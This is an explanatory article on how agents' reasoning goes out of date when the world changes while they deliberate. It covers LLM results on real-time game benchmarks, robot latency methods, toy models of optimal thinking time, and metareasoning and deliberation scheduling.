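# When the World Changes Faster Than an Agent Can Think: Obsolete Deliberation and the Use of General Rules

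## What does it mean for the world to change while an agent thinks?

Obsolete deliberation is reasoning about a situation that changes before the agent can act on its conclusion. In artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, such as a robot, a game-playing program or a person. An agent needs time to compute which action to take. Often nothing important changes in that time, but when something does, a careful answer can turn out worse than a hasty one.

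*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on Snake, a computer game in which a snake moves across a grid one cell at a time, eats food that appears and disappears, and dies if its head hits a wall, an obstacle or its own body. One agent used DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. The agent received the board at step 1 and began planning a series of moves. It correctly worked out that eating the nearest food would lead to a collision later, and that the food would last long enough for the snake to leave it for the moment. But the game kept running while the agent reasoned. At step 3 the agent was still reasoning about the board from step 1, and when it carried out its moves, it steered the snake into a wall.

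### Static and dynamic environments

Deliberation is the computation an agent does to choose what to do. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook on artificial intelligence, Russell and Norvig (1995) call an environment dynamic for an agent if it can change while that agent is deliberating, and static otherwise. Taxi driving is dynamic. Chess without a clock, poker, and backgammon are static, since nobody else moves during the agent's turn. They call chess with a clock semidynamic because the position stays the same while the player thinks, but the player's prospects get worse with time. A chess player who thinks too long may lose on time, but the move is still a good answer to the position on the board. In Snake, the position changes while the player thinks, so a move that was good when the player started thinking may be bad by the time it is made.

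Whether a world counts as dynamic depends on how long the agent takes to decide. A world that changes once an hour is dynamic for an agent that needs two hours, but effectively static for one that needs a second.

Latency is the time between the observation a decision is based on and the moment the decision takes effect. *Retriever* (2026), a paper on robots that handle objects, states that if computing an action takes time δ, the action at time t cannot depend on any observation later than t − δ. Latency can be longer than δ because the observation may already be old when the computation starts.

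Work other than deliberation can also delay an action. Travnik, Mathewson and colleagues (2018), in *Reactive Reinforcement Learning in Asynchronous Environments*, examined SARSA, a standard algorithm that learns from experience how much reward to expect from each action. In its usual form, the program observes the new state, chooses an action, updates its estimates, and only then acts, so the update delays an action it has already chosen. They moved the update to after the action. In one of their tests, a robot arm moved towards an egg, and a person pressed a button to stop it. Both versions had learned to stop, and both had an extra 50-millisecond delay to imitate a heavier update. The version with the usual ordering broke more than four times as many eggs as the other. Only four people took part and the delay was artificial, but the test isolates latency well because the two versions differed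 only in when they acted on what they had learned.

A conclusion is stale if its premises about the current state no longer hold when the agent uses it. Staleness differs from both bad reasoning and being too slow to act. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider et al., 2026) trains language models on games like Snake and Frogger. It sorts failures into logic errors, where the agent reasons wrongly about the current state and acts on it, and real-time errors, where events overtake an agent that has not yet acted, as when a car hits the frog while its controller is still reasoning. The crash in Snake fits neither category well, because the agent did act and had reasoned correctly about the board it was given. The paper uses a separate term, the "stale state problem", for reasoning from outdated information.

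### Plans, policies and general rules

A plan is a sequence of actions, such as "left, left, up", worked out for one starting situation. A policy maps whatever the agent may observe to an action. It does not have to be a table with an entry for every case. Russell and Norvig give the example of a calculator's square-root function, which computes the root of any positive number with a few lines of code instead of a stored list.

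Wen and colleagues tried both forms in their planning agent. In one version, the model wrote a list of moves, which the agent carried out in order. In another, the model wrote a short program, which ran again on each new observation and returned one move. That program is a policy, and unlike the list, it can respond to an obstacle that has moved since the model wrote it.

A general rule is a statement or procedure that holds across many situations, so it still holds when the state changes. The instructions for Freeway, another of Wen and colleagues' games, show the difference between a general rule and a fact about the current turn. The player crosses eight lanes of traffic along the column x = 0. The instructions give a rule of motion that holds for the whole game: if a car moving right at speed s covers the cells from τ to h at turn t₁, it will cover the cells from τ + s(T − t₁) to h +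 s(T − t₁) at a later turn T. They also list where the cars are now. In one sample, a car of speed 12 in lane 7 covers the cells from −11 to 0 at turn 10, so it blocks the player's column. By the rule, it covers the cells from 1 to 12 at turn 11, so the fact that it blocks the column is true for only one turn.

An agent that knows the rule, and knows that its observation is three turns old, can also use the rule to update the list of positions and work out where the cars must be now.

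### The synchronous loop and the real-time loop

Researchers mostly test agents in simulated environments, and the program that connects the agent to the environment determines whether the world can change while the agent thinks. Schneider and colleagues write out the two forms of this program line by line. The synchronous loop runs as follows.

1. The environment gives the agent the current state.
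2. The agent reasons for as long as it needs and returns an action.
3. The environment applies the action and computes the next state.
4. The loop starts again.

The environment cannot change until the agent has answered, so a model that takes a week to answer faces the same world as one that takes a second.

In the real-time loop the environment keeps its own time, with a fixed update interval Δ.

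1. The environment gives the agent the current state, and the agent starts to reason.
2. The environment waits for Δ and no longer.
3. If the agent has an action ready, the environment applies it. If not, the environment applies a default action.
4. The environment computes the next state, and the loop starts again, whether or not the agent has finished.

*ROAR* (2026), a benchmark of multiplayer shooting games, gets the same effect by running the environment and each agent as separate threads. At every tick, the environment checks a buffer and uses the agent's action if there is one, or the default if there isn't.

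The harm caused by slow thinking depends largely on the default action. In Wen and colleagues' versions of Snake and Freeway, the agent keeps moving in the same direction by default, which in Snake may lose the game. In their version of Overcooked, a two-player cooking game, the agent stands idle and loses only some time. *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference* (Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues, 2024) treats the default as a separate policy, β, which acts whenever the agent has no action ready. On this account, β acts in place of a slow agent most of the time, and β is usually very simple.

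If Δ is longer than the agent ever takes to decide, the real-time loop produces the same history of states and actions as the synchronous loop. An action is always ready at the third step, so the environment never uses the default, and it applies each action to the state for which the agent chose it. Schneider and colleagues point out this limit. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) describes the same relation in reverse, treating synchronous environments as the special case of asynchronous ones in which the environment waits for the agent.

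An agent can come close to the limit in practice. Wen and colleagues measure the interval between moves in tokens, the word fragments a language model writes one at a time. Their planning agent's score at Snake rose from 0.02 to 0.96 out of 1 as the interval grew from 4,000 tokens to 32,000. At the speed they measured, about 0.047 seconds per token, 32,000 tokens take about twenty-five minutes. An interval of 8,000 tokens takes roughly six minutes, and a snake moving at that pace was still far too fast for this agent.

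Time can be counted in tokens, but *Realtime-Bench* (2026) describes the alternative of using the wall clock. Several recent benchmarks run the environment by the wall clock, which captures how much slowness hurts a model in use but makes the result depend on the speed of the hardware serving the model at the time. A token count gives the same result on any machine but leaves out delays unrelated to writing tokens. *GPTNT* (2026), a wall-clock benchmark in which two models cooperate to defuse a bomb, can also run the same game synchronously. In that mode, the bomb's clock stops while a model writes and advances by a fixed amount each time the model handling the bomb takes a turn.

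The choice of loop can change which abilities a test measures. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark from Meta, uses environments that change independently of the agent. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had the best overall score of the models tested, 42%, but failed on the time-sensitive tasks. A synchronous test would not have exposed that weakness.

### Planners and the frozen start state

The planning programs of the 1970s and 1980s were a precursor of the synchronous loop. They searched for a sequence of actions that would reach a goal, and a separate process then executed the sequence. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988), Bratman, Israel and Pollack noted that this division of labour assumed that the start state, the conditions for which the program was planning, would not change before execution. Designers could believe this because they also assumed that the agent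 was alone and that only its own actions changed anything.

Some designers added modules that monitored execution and replanned when something went wrong. Bratman and his co-authors observed that these modules repeated the mistake, since they too assumed that the world would stay the same while they worked. Decision theory didn't help much either, because it described an agent that picks the action with the highest expected utility but left out the time a real agent needs to find out which action that is. They argued that the longer an agent deliberates, the more likely the world is to change in ways that undermine the assumptions of the deliberation.

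By then, other researchers were working on the problem too. Some compiled knowledge in advance so that an agent had little reasoning left to do when it had to act. Others studied how a program might reason about the value of its own reasoning. Bratman and his co-authors proposed that an agent should let its existing plans limit what it reconsiders. Later experimenters tested this idea in a simulated grid called Tileworld.

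Software for agents continued to assume that the world stays still while an agent decides. Russell and Norvig's 1995 simulator, printed in the same chapter as their definition of a dynamic environment, collects an action from every agent before it updates the state. The simulator allows events that no agent causes, such as rain, but they can start only between decisions. Travnik and colleagues found the same design in most software libraries for reinforcement learning, the training of agents by reward. These libraries accept an action and immediately return the next state. Language-model agents were developed on similar tasks. The assumption does no harm in much coding and mathematics, because a file of code does not change on its own while a model reads it.

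### Design-time, offline and online computation

An agent's behaviour depends on three kinds of computation done at different times, and only the last has to keep pace with the world. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents* distinguishes them in its section *Designing Agents*. The designer does design-time computation to make the agent. The agent does offline computation before it has to act, and online computation between observing and acting.

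A thermostat is an extreme case. It computes almost nothing as it runs, although designing it to switch at the right temperatures may take a good deal of effort. Similarly, a robot that paints car parts in a factory senses that a part is in position and runs through its fixed movements. With almost no online computation, there is almost no latency, so the world has little chance to change before the device acts. However, such a robot would not detect that a different part had arrived.

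Most agents mix the three. The third edition of *Designing Agents* (2023) describes a medical diagnosis system that learns offline how diseases and symptoms go together, then must deal promptly with a particular patient online. The work is divided this way because general knowledge about diseases is available before the patient arrives, but the patient's own symptoms are not. An agent also typically has far more time offline than online.

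The textbook counts learning as offline computation. For a language model whose weights stay fixed after release, training fits better under design time, because it ends before the agent exists in its final form. Everything the model writes while a game or market is changing is online reasoning. The planning agent in Snake reasoned online as though it were reasoning offline. That is harmless in a synchronous loop, which may be one reason the habit is so common. The textbook calls offline reasoning a simplifying assumption that usually doesn't hold for an agent in an environment.

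### Three speeds

How far an agent can rely on its reasoning depends on three speeds, which people easily run together when they call a world "fast".

One is the speed at which the state changes. For a taxi, the positions of other cars change from second to second.

Another is how fast the rules governing those changes themselves change. Brakes stop a taxi in a certain distance on a dry road, and that stays true for hours, until it rains. Russell and Norvig use this example to compare an agent that reasons from a model of its brakes, which can correct the model once, with an agent built from fixed responses, which needs many of them rewritten. Rules within one environment can also differ in how long they last. In Wen and colleagues' Overcooked, the kitchen layout stays fixed, but the second cook follows a script that chooses at random between taking an onion to a pot and leaving it on a counter,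 so a pattern in that cook's behaviour may hold for a while and then fail. The line between state and rule depends partly on the description. One could count a wet road as part of the state and write a braking rule for every surface, and then no rule would ever change. What matters to the agent is how long the statement it relies on stays true, whether that statement describes a state or a rule.

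The last factor is the agent's computing speed, which matters only relative to the other two. Riemer and colleagues write τ_M for the time between two steps of the environment and τ_θ for the time the agent takes to choose an action. The action then arrives ⌈τ_θ/τ_M⌉ steps (the ratio rounded up) after the state it responds to, and the default policy acts in all but the last of those steps. If a game advances every 8,000 tokens and a model writes 20,000 before it acts, its action arrives three steps late and the default policy covers the first two. Time pressure, the scarcity of computation between two changes of the environment, therefore depends on both the agent and the environment, so a faster computer reduces it even if the environment stays the same.

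A "fast" world may be one whose state changes too quickly for the agent to reason about it, but whose rules change slowly enough for the agent to learn them. A high-speed version of Freeway would be an example. If the rules change as quickly as the state, as they might against an opponent who keeps changing tactics, general knowledge has no obvious advantage over knowledge of the particular case.

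Slow reasoning can still work when the state changes quickly. Riemer and colleagues show that in a fully deterministic environment, delaying an action does no harm in itself, although the agent may still do worse because it takes the default action in the meantime. If the cars in Freeway always move by the rule and no new ones appear, an agent that knows how long it will take to decide can plan for where the cars will be when its decision takes effect.

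## When does reasoning go out of date before it can be used?

The slow agent that plans ahead in Freeway is an exception to a simple argument that reasoning is useless in a fast-changing world. *Computational Limits*, a section of *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents*, gives an everyday version of this argument, in which an agent that spends ten minutes finding the best action may only learn what it should have done ten minutes earlier. The full argument is as follows.

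1. Working out the best action for the current situation takes time.
2. The situation changes in that time.
3. The agent cannot foresee the change.
4. The change affects which action is best.
5. In the new situation, the answer to the old one is worth less than an immediate response would have earned.
6. The agent cannot make the world wait.
7. Therefore, the agent does better to act at once on what it already knows than to reason about the case.

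The conclusion follows if all six premises hold. But a change is usually likely rather than certain, and some thinking takes much less than ten minutes. The textbook concludes only that an agent must balance the quality of its answer against the time it takes. One way to do this is to use an anytime algorithm, which keeps a usable answer ready while improving it.

### A small model of thinking time

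A toy model shows how the trade works. It is an illustration with no data behind it. Suppose that unforeseen changes that matter to the choice arrive at random at an average rate λ. The probability that none arrives while the agent thinks for a time τ is then e^(−λτ). The best possible action earns 1, and an immediate reflex earns r, which lies between 0 and 1. Thinking closes the gap between them at rate k, so a choice reached after time τ earns 1 − (1 − r)e^(−kτ) if nothing has changed. A stale choice earns 0. The expected payoff is

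V(τ) = e^(−λτ) × [1 − (1 − r)e^(−kτ)].

At τ = 0 this equals r, the payoff of the reflex. The slope of the curve is

V′(τ) = e^(−λτ) × [(1 − r)(λ + k)e^(−kτ) − λ].

The expression in square brackets shrinks as τ grows. If it is zero or negative at the start, thinking only ever lowers the payoff. It is positive at the start when (1 − r)(λ + k) > λ, which rearranges to

λ < k(1 − r)/r.

When this condition holds, the payoff rises until the bracket reaches zero and falls afterwards, so the best thinking time is

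τ* = (1/k) ln[(1 − r)(λ + k)/λ].

With r = 0.5 and k = 1, thinking is worthwhile only if λ is below 1. The last column of the table gives the payoff of an agent that always thinks for 1.7 units of time, which is the best duration in the slowest-changing of the three worlds.

| Rate of change λ | Best thinking time τ* | Payoff at τ* | Payoff after thinking for 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
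| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0 (act at once) | 0.50 | 0.03 |

In the middle row, some thought beats the reflex, but the habit suited to the slow world does worse than no thought. The rate of change below which thinking beats the reflex also depends on the agent. Doubling the speed of thought k doubles this threshold, while a better reflex lowers it. With r = 0.9, thinking beats the reflex only if λ is below about 0.11. An agent with good general rules, which tend to outlast changes of state, therefore has less to gain from reasoning about the case.

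λ depends on the task. In coding, λ is usually zero, so the argument fails at its second premise. Schneider and colleagues also count most computer-use tasks as static, but some change while the model reasons, such as bidding in a live auction. *Realtime-Bench* tests models on 50 web and game tasks of this kind, with the clock either paused or running during reasoning. At high reasoning effort, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 completed 70% of the tasks with the clock paused and 14% with it running. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 70% to 24%.

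More reasoning helped all six models in this comparison when the clock was paused, but results were mixed when the simulated clock advanced one second for every 64 tokens. Higher effort then lowered Claude Opus 5's success rate from 44% to 30%, but raised the rate for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, from 24% to 36%. In terms of the toy model, Claude Opus 5 was already reasoning for longer than its best time at the lower effort, while Kimi K3 was stopping too early.

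These figures reflect other problems besides staleness. A late answer can miss a deadline even if it would still have been correct. An AI judge reviewed the failures that occurred with the clock running and attributed 41% to timing, and many of the others to incomplete attempts or mistakes in operating the interface.

### Change that an agent can predict

Change that the agent can predict and plan for, like the traffic in Freeway, doesn't count toward λ. Some of the clearest tests use robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. These models compute a batch of movements at a time, and the robot keeps moving during the computation.

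Tang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *VLASH*, use the fact that the robot's next few movements are already settled. If computation starts when the robot is at position s₁, and the robot will make movements a₁ and a₂ before the new batch of movements is ready, the model plans from s₁ + a₁ + a₂ instead of s₁. They tested the method on simulated throwing, catching and balancing tasks with a delay of four control steps. The robot succeeded 81.7% of the time, compared with 51.2% when it simply switched to each new batch as it arrived. At ping-pong, a real robot returned 11 of 20 serves with the new method and none with any of the three other methods they tried.

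The method predicts only the robot's own position. The camera image is still old, so it doesn't show whether a ball or a person has moved since it was taken. *EagleVLA* (2026) reports that predicting the robot's state helps less as latency grows, because it leaves out changes in the surroundings. Training for long delays can also make a model worse at short ones. Agouzoul (2026), in *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models*, compared versions of the VLASH method trained for different delays. The version trained for delays of up to 15 steps did better at long delays than one trained for up to 4, but its success rate at short delays was nearly ten percentage points lower.

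### How much reward delay must cost

Riemer and colleagues worked out how much reward an agent must lose when the environment keeps changing while the agent thinks. They use a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent acting in steps, in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. They add the default policy β and measure loss as regret, the reward an agent misses compared with one that takes the best action at every step of the environment.

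Their theorem splits the regret over a period T into three parts. It uses τ_M (the environment's step time), τ_θ (the agent's computing time) and τ_I (the average time between the agent's actions). The bounds apply to the worst environment the agent could face and give orders of magnitude.

- Regret from learning is at least of the order of √(T/τ_I). It grows more slowly than T, so the loss per second can shrink towards zero as the agent learns.
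- Regret from inaction is of the order of (T/τ_I) × (τ_I − τ_M)/τ_M. This equals T/τ_M − T/τ_I, the number of steps in the period minus the number of the agent's own actions, which is simply the number of steps that the default policy handles.
- Regret from delay is at least of the order of (T/τ_I) × (1 − pⁿ), averaged over the agent's thinking times. Here n is the number of environment steps that pass while the agent chooses, and p measures how predictable the environment is.

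The value p is the probability of the most likely next state, in the combination of state and action where that probability is lowest. In a deterministic environment p is 1, so pⁿ is 1 however long the agent thinks, and the bound on regret from delay is zero. If p is 0.99 and the agent takes 70 steps to choose, pⁿ is about 0.49. The expression has the same form as the toy model, with pⁿ in place of e^(−λτ), the probability that no surprise has arrived.

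The proof uses a ring of states, each with its own correct action. At every step the environment stays in the same state with probability p or moves to the next state along. The proof assumes that a delayed agent can do no better than take the correct action for the state it last saw, but an agent that knows p sometimes can. If p is 0.9, after 20 steps the state is unchanged with probability 0.12 but exactly two places further on with probability 0.29, so the agent should choose the action for the state two places ahead. Part of the loss that the paper's example attributes to delay therefore comes from failing to predict. The bound does hold if the environment instead jumps to a random state among very many, because no other state is then a better guess.

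### Staggered inference

An agent that finishes one computation before it starts the next cannot act more often than once every τ_θ. If τ_θ is longer than τ_M, the agent keeps accumulating regret from inaction, however much it learns. Riemer and colleagues remove this regret by running several copies of the same network at once, each on its own processor and each starting from a newer state than the one before.

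The copies have to start at staggered times, because if they all started together, they would finish together and their actions would overwrite one another. One of the paper's two algorithms spaces the copies by the longest computation time seen so far, which gives very regular actions. The other uses the average time, which needs fewer copies but makes the intervals less even. A network that takes 70 steps to choose an action needs about 70 staggered copies to act at every step, and each action is still based on a state that is 70 steps old.

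The experiments used video games running at about 60 frames a second, with "do nothing" as the default action. In Pokémon Blue, agents had to win a series of battles or catch a series of creatures. An agent with 100 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) acted once every 70 frames when it alternated between computing and acting. With staggered inference and learning in parallel, the agent progressed through the game faster. Its progress per active button press did not differ significantly, so the gain came from pressing buttons more often.

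Tetris penalises inaction more heavily because the pieces keep falling. Agents with a single inference process did no better than random play once the network reached a million parameters. Agents with staggered inference processes scored much higher, even with the roughly ten-second delay of a billion-parameter network.

In the Atari games, staggering seems to stop helping when the game is too unpredictable. In Boxing, where the computer opponent moves unpredictably, agents struggled to reach human level even with a delay of three frames, a twentieth of a second. In Krull, a more predictable game, agents beat the human score despite significant delays. The games differ in other ways too, so this comparison is only suggestive.

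In the Tetris tests, every agent used the same small network, and the experimenters imposed the delays they had measured for larger networks. The tests therefore isolate the effect of timing and cannot show whether a larger network would choose better moves. The agents also played Pokémon and Tetris well below human level, and Riemer and colleagues expect more intricate play to suffer more from delay.

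They conclude that slow models are limited by how unpredictable the environment is during the computation, not by the speed of change in itself. The theorem and the games support this for an agent with enough hardware to run the copies. Speed still matters indirectly, because in a world that runs twice as fast, twice as many surprises can happen during the same computation. A regularity also helps only an agent that has learned it, so an agent that doesn't know the rule of motion in Freeway can't predict the traffic any better than if it were random.

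### Change that does not matter, and answers that survive it

Many changes don't affect which action is best. In an appendix, Riemer and colleagues tighten their bound on regret from delay by grouping together all states that share a best action, so that only moves between groups count. In the toy model, if unforeseen changes arrive at rate 2 but only a quarter of them affect the choice, λ is 0.5 and thinking is worthwhile again, though only slightly.

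To benefit from this, an agent has to tell which changes matter without starting its reasoning again. *Generating Optimal Plans in Highly-Dynamic Domains* (Fritz and McIlraith, 2012) describes a planner that can. The paper's example is a football-playing robot that receives new sensor readings ten times a second. The robot is considering a plan to turn towards the goal and then drive there with the ball. The planner works backwards through the actions from the intended result to find what must be true now for the plan to succeed. Here, the ball must be less than 10 centimetres away, within reach of the robot's grippers. Most movements of the robot's teammates make no difference, and the plan still works if the ball rolls closer during planning, so the planner carries on. But if the ball rolls out of reach, the planner needs a plan that starts by approaching it again.

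The planner stores such conditions for every sequence of actions it considers, along with the costs, and indexes the facts each one depends on. When a fact changes, it updates only the entries that mention that fact and continues the search from there. In one test problem, the researchers changed a single relevant quantity. On average, recovery was about 34 times faster than planning again from scratch when updating the stored entries was enough, and about 11 times faster when the planner also had to search further. Every change in the test affected at least one stored condition, so these savings came from reusing earlier work.

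The world can change again while a planner recovers from earlier changes, so each recovery must be shorter than the last for the planner to catch up. Fritz and McIlraith describe a planner that takes 10 seconds to plan and then 8 seconds to deal with what changed in the meantime. Fewer things change in 8 seconds than in 10, so the next recovery might take 6 seconds, and so on until no change arrives before the planner finishes. Planning from scratch takes about as long after a small change as after a large one, so a planner that starts over each time never catches up if changes arrive faster than it can finish.

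They tested this by changing a random quantity at regular intervals. One air-travel problem took 0.34 seconds to plan when nothing changed. With a change of up to 40% every 68 milliseconds, the planner still found an up-to-date optimal plan in every run if it dealt with each change as it happened. When it finished the old plan before repairing it, it succeeded in 43% of runs. On a larger problem, with ten changes in the time that planning would normally take, even immediate repair succeeded in at most 20% of runs. Reusing earlier planning work therefore lets an agent handle faster change, but only up to a limit.

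Robots can instead correct a stale answer at the last moment. Agouzoul tested a method in which a large, slow network plans a batch of movements and a much smaller one uses the latest observation to adjust each movement just before the robot makes it. In simulated physics tasks with a delay of eight steps, this method solved more than 90% of cases, while the uncorrected version solved fewer than 40%. The corrected version also did better than VLASH at nearly all delays in those tasks. Much of the slow network's plan was evidently still useful, since a small network could update it.

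The toy model can allow for this by giving a stale choice a payoff s instead of zero. If s is smaller than r, some thought then beats the reflex when λ is below k(1 − r)/(r − s). With r = 0.5 and k = 1, raising s from 0 to 0.25 doubles this threshold from 1 to 2. If a stale choice is as good as the reflex, there is no threshold and some thought is always better than none.

### When utilities shift during the computation

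How much a stale answer loses depends on how far the world has moved since the agent worked it out. Grau-Moya and Braun (2013), in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making in Changing Environments*, give a measure of this loss, using mathematics from the physics of systems that are out of equilibrium. Their agent has bounded rationality, meaning that it pays a cost for the computation needed to change its behaviour. It starts with a policy p₀, here a probability for each possible action x. When the utility of each action changes by ΔU(x), the best new policy for an agent with limited resources is

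p₁(x) = p₀(x)e^(bΔU(x)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The resource parameter b (β in the original, renamed to avoid confusion with the default policy) is large for an agent that can compute cheaply. An agent with b close to zero hardly changes its behaviour at all.

The theory of bounded rationality normally assumes that utilities stay fixed while the agent computes p₁. Grau-Moya and Braun drop this assumption. In their version, the agent notices the change one step late, so it takes one more action from the old policy before it updates. The utility it wastes in that step is

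(1/b) Σ p₀(x) log[p₀(x)/p₁(x)].

The sum is a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If the old policy and the new one are nearly the same, the lag does almost no harm.

They then spread the same change over N equal steps, with the policy always one step behind. The total waste falls toward zero as N grows and the change becomes slower. In their simulation, the agent starts with equal probabilities for two actions, and the utility of one falls by 2 while that of the other rises by 5. For b = 5, their formulas give a possible gain of about 4.9 after accounting for computation. The agent wastes about 3.4 of this if the change comes all at once, and about 0.7 if it comes in four steps.

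In the four-step case, almost all the waste occurs in the first step, because by the second the agent has switched to the better action, which stays better until the end. Grau-Moya and Braun warn that this depends on the environment changing in a steady direction, and that an agent with ample resources can still lose a lot in other environments. If the best action keeps switching, an agent with a large b almost always chooses the one that was best a step earlier.

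The simulated agent never predicts how utilities will change. They change by the same amount at every step, so an agent that noticed the trend could choose based on the utilities it expects at the next step instead of those from the last one. The formula therefore gives the loss from lag for an agent that only reacts to past changes, and prediction could recover part of that loss.

### Holding the world still

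Some agents can stop or slow changes in their situation while they think. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, 2015) gives the example of a drone, which gravity and other forces act on even while it thinks. The drone can spend energy to stay in place, or it can drift and have to act from a different state when it finishes thinking. The usual model of online planning assumes that an agent can stay in place without using any resources.

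Riemer and colleagues suggest making the default policy safe, so that an agent can rely on it without causing irreversible harm. Similarly, a driver who is unsure of the way can pull over, but stopping in the middle of a motorway would be dangerous.

Suppose the agent in the toy model can hold the world still, but doing so lowers its payoff by c per unit of time. The payoff becomes 1 − (1 − r)e^(−kτ) − cτ, and holding the world still to think is better than acting at once if c is below k(1 − r). With r = 0.5, k = 1 and c = 0.1, the agent does best by holding and thinking for about 1.6 units of time, for a payoff of 0.74. Without the option to hold, the best choice in the fastest world of the table, where λ = 2, is to act at once, for a payoff of 0.5. Acting at once would again be best if c were above 0.5.

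## How long should an agent think before it acts?

Few agents can delay acting without losing something, so most have to decide when to stop thinking. An anytime algorithm lets them stop at any moment and use the best answer so far. For example, a route planner can start with any route that reaches the destination and replace it whenever it finds a shorter one. The route never gets longer, but the traveller may still end up worse off by waiting for a better one.

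### Solution quality against time

*Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* illustrates this with a graph. One curve shows how much the agent's best action so far would have been worth at time zero. It rises in jumps because it changes only when the algorithm finds a better action. A straight line shows the penalty for waiting, and subtracting the penalty from the curve gives the net value of acting at each moment. In this example, the net value peaks after about 2.5 units of time, and an agent that thinks longer than 4.3 units does worse than one that acts on its first guess. According to the textbook, the real penalty is rarely a straight line, since it usually depends on deadlines the agent may not know.

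If both curves have a simple form, the agent can calculate the peak. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, consider a clinician who must choose a treatment while the patient's condition gets worse. The answer improves at rate k and delay costs c per second, so the net value after t seconds is

u(t) = 1 − e^(−kt) − ct.

This is the earlier formula for an agent that pays to hold the world still, with a reflex worth nothing. The clinician should stop when another instant of thought would gain exactly as much as it costs, which happens at

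t* = (1/k) ln(k/c).

With k = 0.1 and c = 0.04, the best thinking time is 9.16 seconds and the net value is 0.23. Doubling the delay penalty c to 0.08 cuts the best time to 2.23 seconds and the net value to 0.02.

### The value of computation

An agent often doesn't know in advance how its answer will improve with more thought. In 1991, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed a rule that an agent can apply to one computation at a time. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the decision if the agent performs it and then continues optimally, minus a penalty for the computing involved. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the same idea to language models. An agent that looks only one step ahead can use the rule as follows.

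1. Find the action that looks best now and its expected payoff.
2. For each available computation, estimate the expected payoff of the best action after seeing the result.
3. Subtract the current payoff and the cost of the delay.
4. If any computation has a positive value, perform the one with the highest value and start again. Otherwise, act.

Conitzer and Sandholm (2003), in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, describe a robot that can dig at one of three sites. The first has a 1/8 chance of holding gold, the second a 1/2 chance of holding silver, and the third a 1/2 chance of holding copper. Finding gold is worth 5, silver 3 and copper 2. Digging and finding nothing is worth 0, and not digging is worth 1. The robot can test a site before digging. The silver and copper tests are always right, and the gold test is right 14 times out of 15. The same calculation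 applies whether a test is a measurement or a computation.

If the robot runs no tests, it should dig for silver, which has an expected payoff of 1.5. Conitzer and Sandholm limit the total time for tests. To illustrate the value of computation, the table instead subtracts from the payoff for each unit of time spent on tests.

| Test | Time taken | Gain in expected payoff | Value if delay costs 0.1 per unit | Value if delay costs 0.2 per unit |
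|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silver | 3 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| Gold | 2 | 0.32 | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| Copper | 2 | 0.25 | 0.05 | −0.15 |

With a delay penalty of 0.2, no test is worth the delay, so the robot should dig for silver at once. With a penalty of 0.1, it should first test for silver. If there is silver, the robot should dig, because also testing for gold would add only 0.06 to the expected payoff while the delay would subtract 0.2. If there is no silver, it should test for copper, which would add 0.5.

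A computation has value only if it might change what the agent does. If copper were worth 1.4 instead of 2, even a free copper test would be useless at the start, because the robot would dig for silver whatever the result.

Looking one step ahead can miss computations that are useful only in combination. In another of Conitzer and Sandholm's examples, a robot finds a gap in the floor that may be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Climbing down a staircase is worth 2, jumping a hole is worth 1, and walking away is worth 0. The wrong manoeuvre destroys the robot, so it must be certain before it tries either. Dropping an object and listening for it to land can never provide that certainty alone, so a one-step estimate gives this test a value of zero. But if the robot has time for two tests, dropping the object first is the best choice, because the result shows which test to do next.

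Subtracting a penalty for time also assumes that the penalty can be separated from the choice of action. *Rational Deployment of CSP Heuristics* (2011) notes that this is possible only under certain assumptions. The main one, according to Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), is that delay doesn't change how the agent ranks its actions. This holds in the digging example, because the metal stays in the ground while the robot runs tests, but not in Snake, where the best move on one turn may be fatal on the next.

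### Deliberation scheduling

An agent may also have to divide its time between different kinds of thinking. *Deliberation Scheduling for Time-Critical Sequential Decision Making* (Dean, Kaelbling and colleagues, 1993) studies this problem with a simulated robot that finds its way around a building. Computing the best action for every position takes too long, so the planner works on a subset of positions called the envelope, such as those along one route to the goal. Outside the envelope, the robot relies on simple reflexes. Deliberation scheduling divides the planner's time between changing the envelope and choosing better actions within it.

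In precursor models, the agent finishes deliberating before it starts to act. It either has a fixed deadline or has unlimited time but is penalized for each unit of delay. The planner needs to know how much a policy usually improves when the envelope grows and how long the improvement takes to compute. Researchers collected 380,000 data points on this. In each round, their planner added to the envelope the number of positions it expected to yield the most improvement per unit of computing time.

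In recurrent models, deliberation and action run in parallel. In the simplest version, the agent's planner and its acting part communicate every n clock ticks. The acting part reports the robot's position and receives the latest policy, which it follows while the planner computes the next one. The robot keeps moving in the meantime, so the planner has to allow for where the robot is likely to be when the next policy is ready. If the robot is outside the new envelope by then, it may have to rely on its reflexes until the next exchange.

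The researchers tested three planners on 25 journeys in a simulation with 5,688 states. A planner that released its policy only once it was optimal needed 246 steps on average to reach the goal. The same algorithm needed 87 steps when it passed on each improved policy as soon as it was ready. A planner that used statistics from earlier runs to choose among 24 deliberation strategies needed 71. Most of the saving came from acting on unfinished policies, but choosing among strategies added a smaller, statistically significant saving. The researchers called these results preliminary because their program still had bugs.

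The planner could choose a strategy quickly during the journey because it looked up each strategy's expected benefit in a table. The researchers had built the table beforehand from about 4,000 runs.

### The cost of deciding how long to think

Without such a table, an agent has to work out how long to think, which also takes time. Deciding how much time to spend on that question takes time too, and so on without end. This is the regress of metareasoning, which is reasoning about which computations to do and when to stop.

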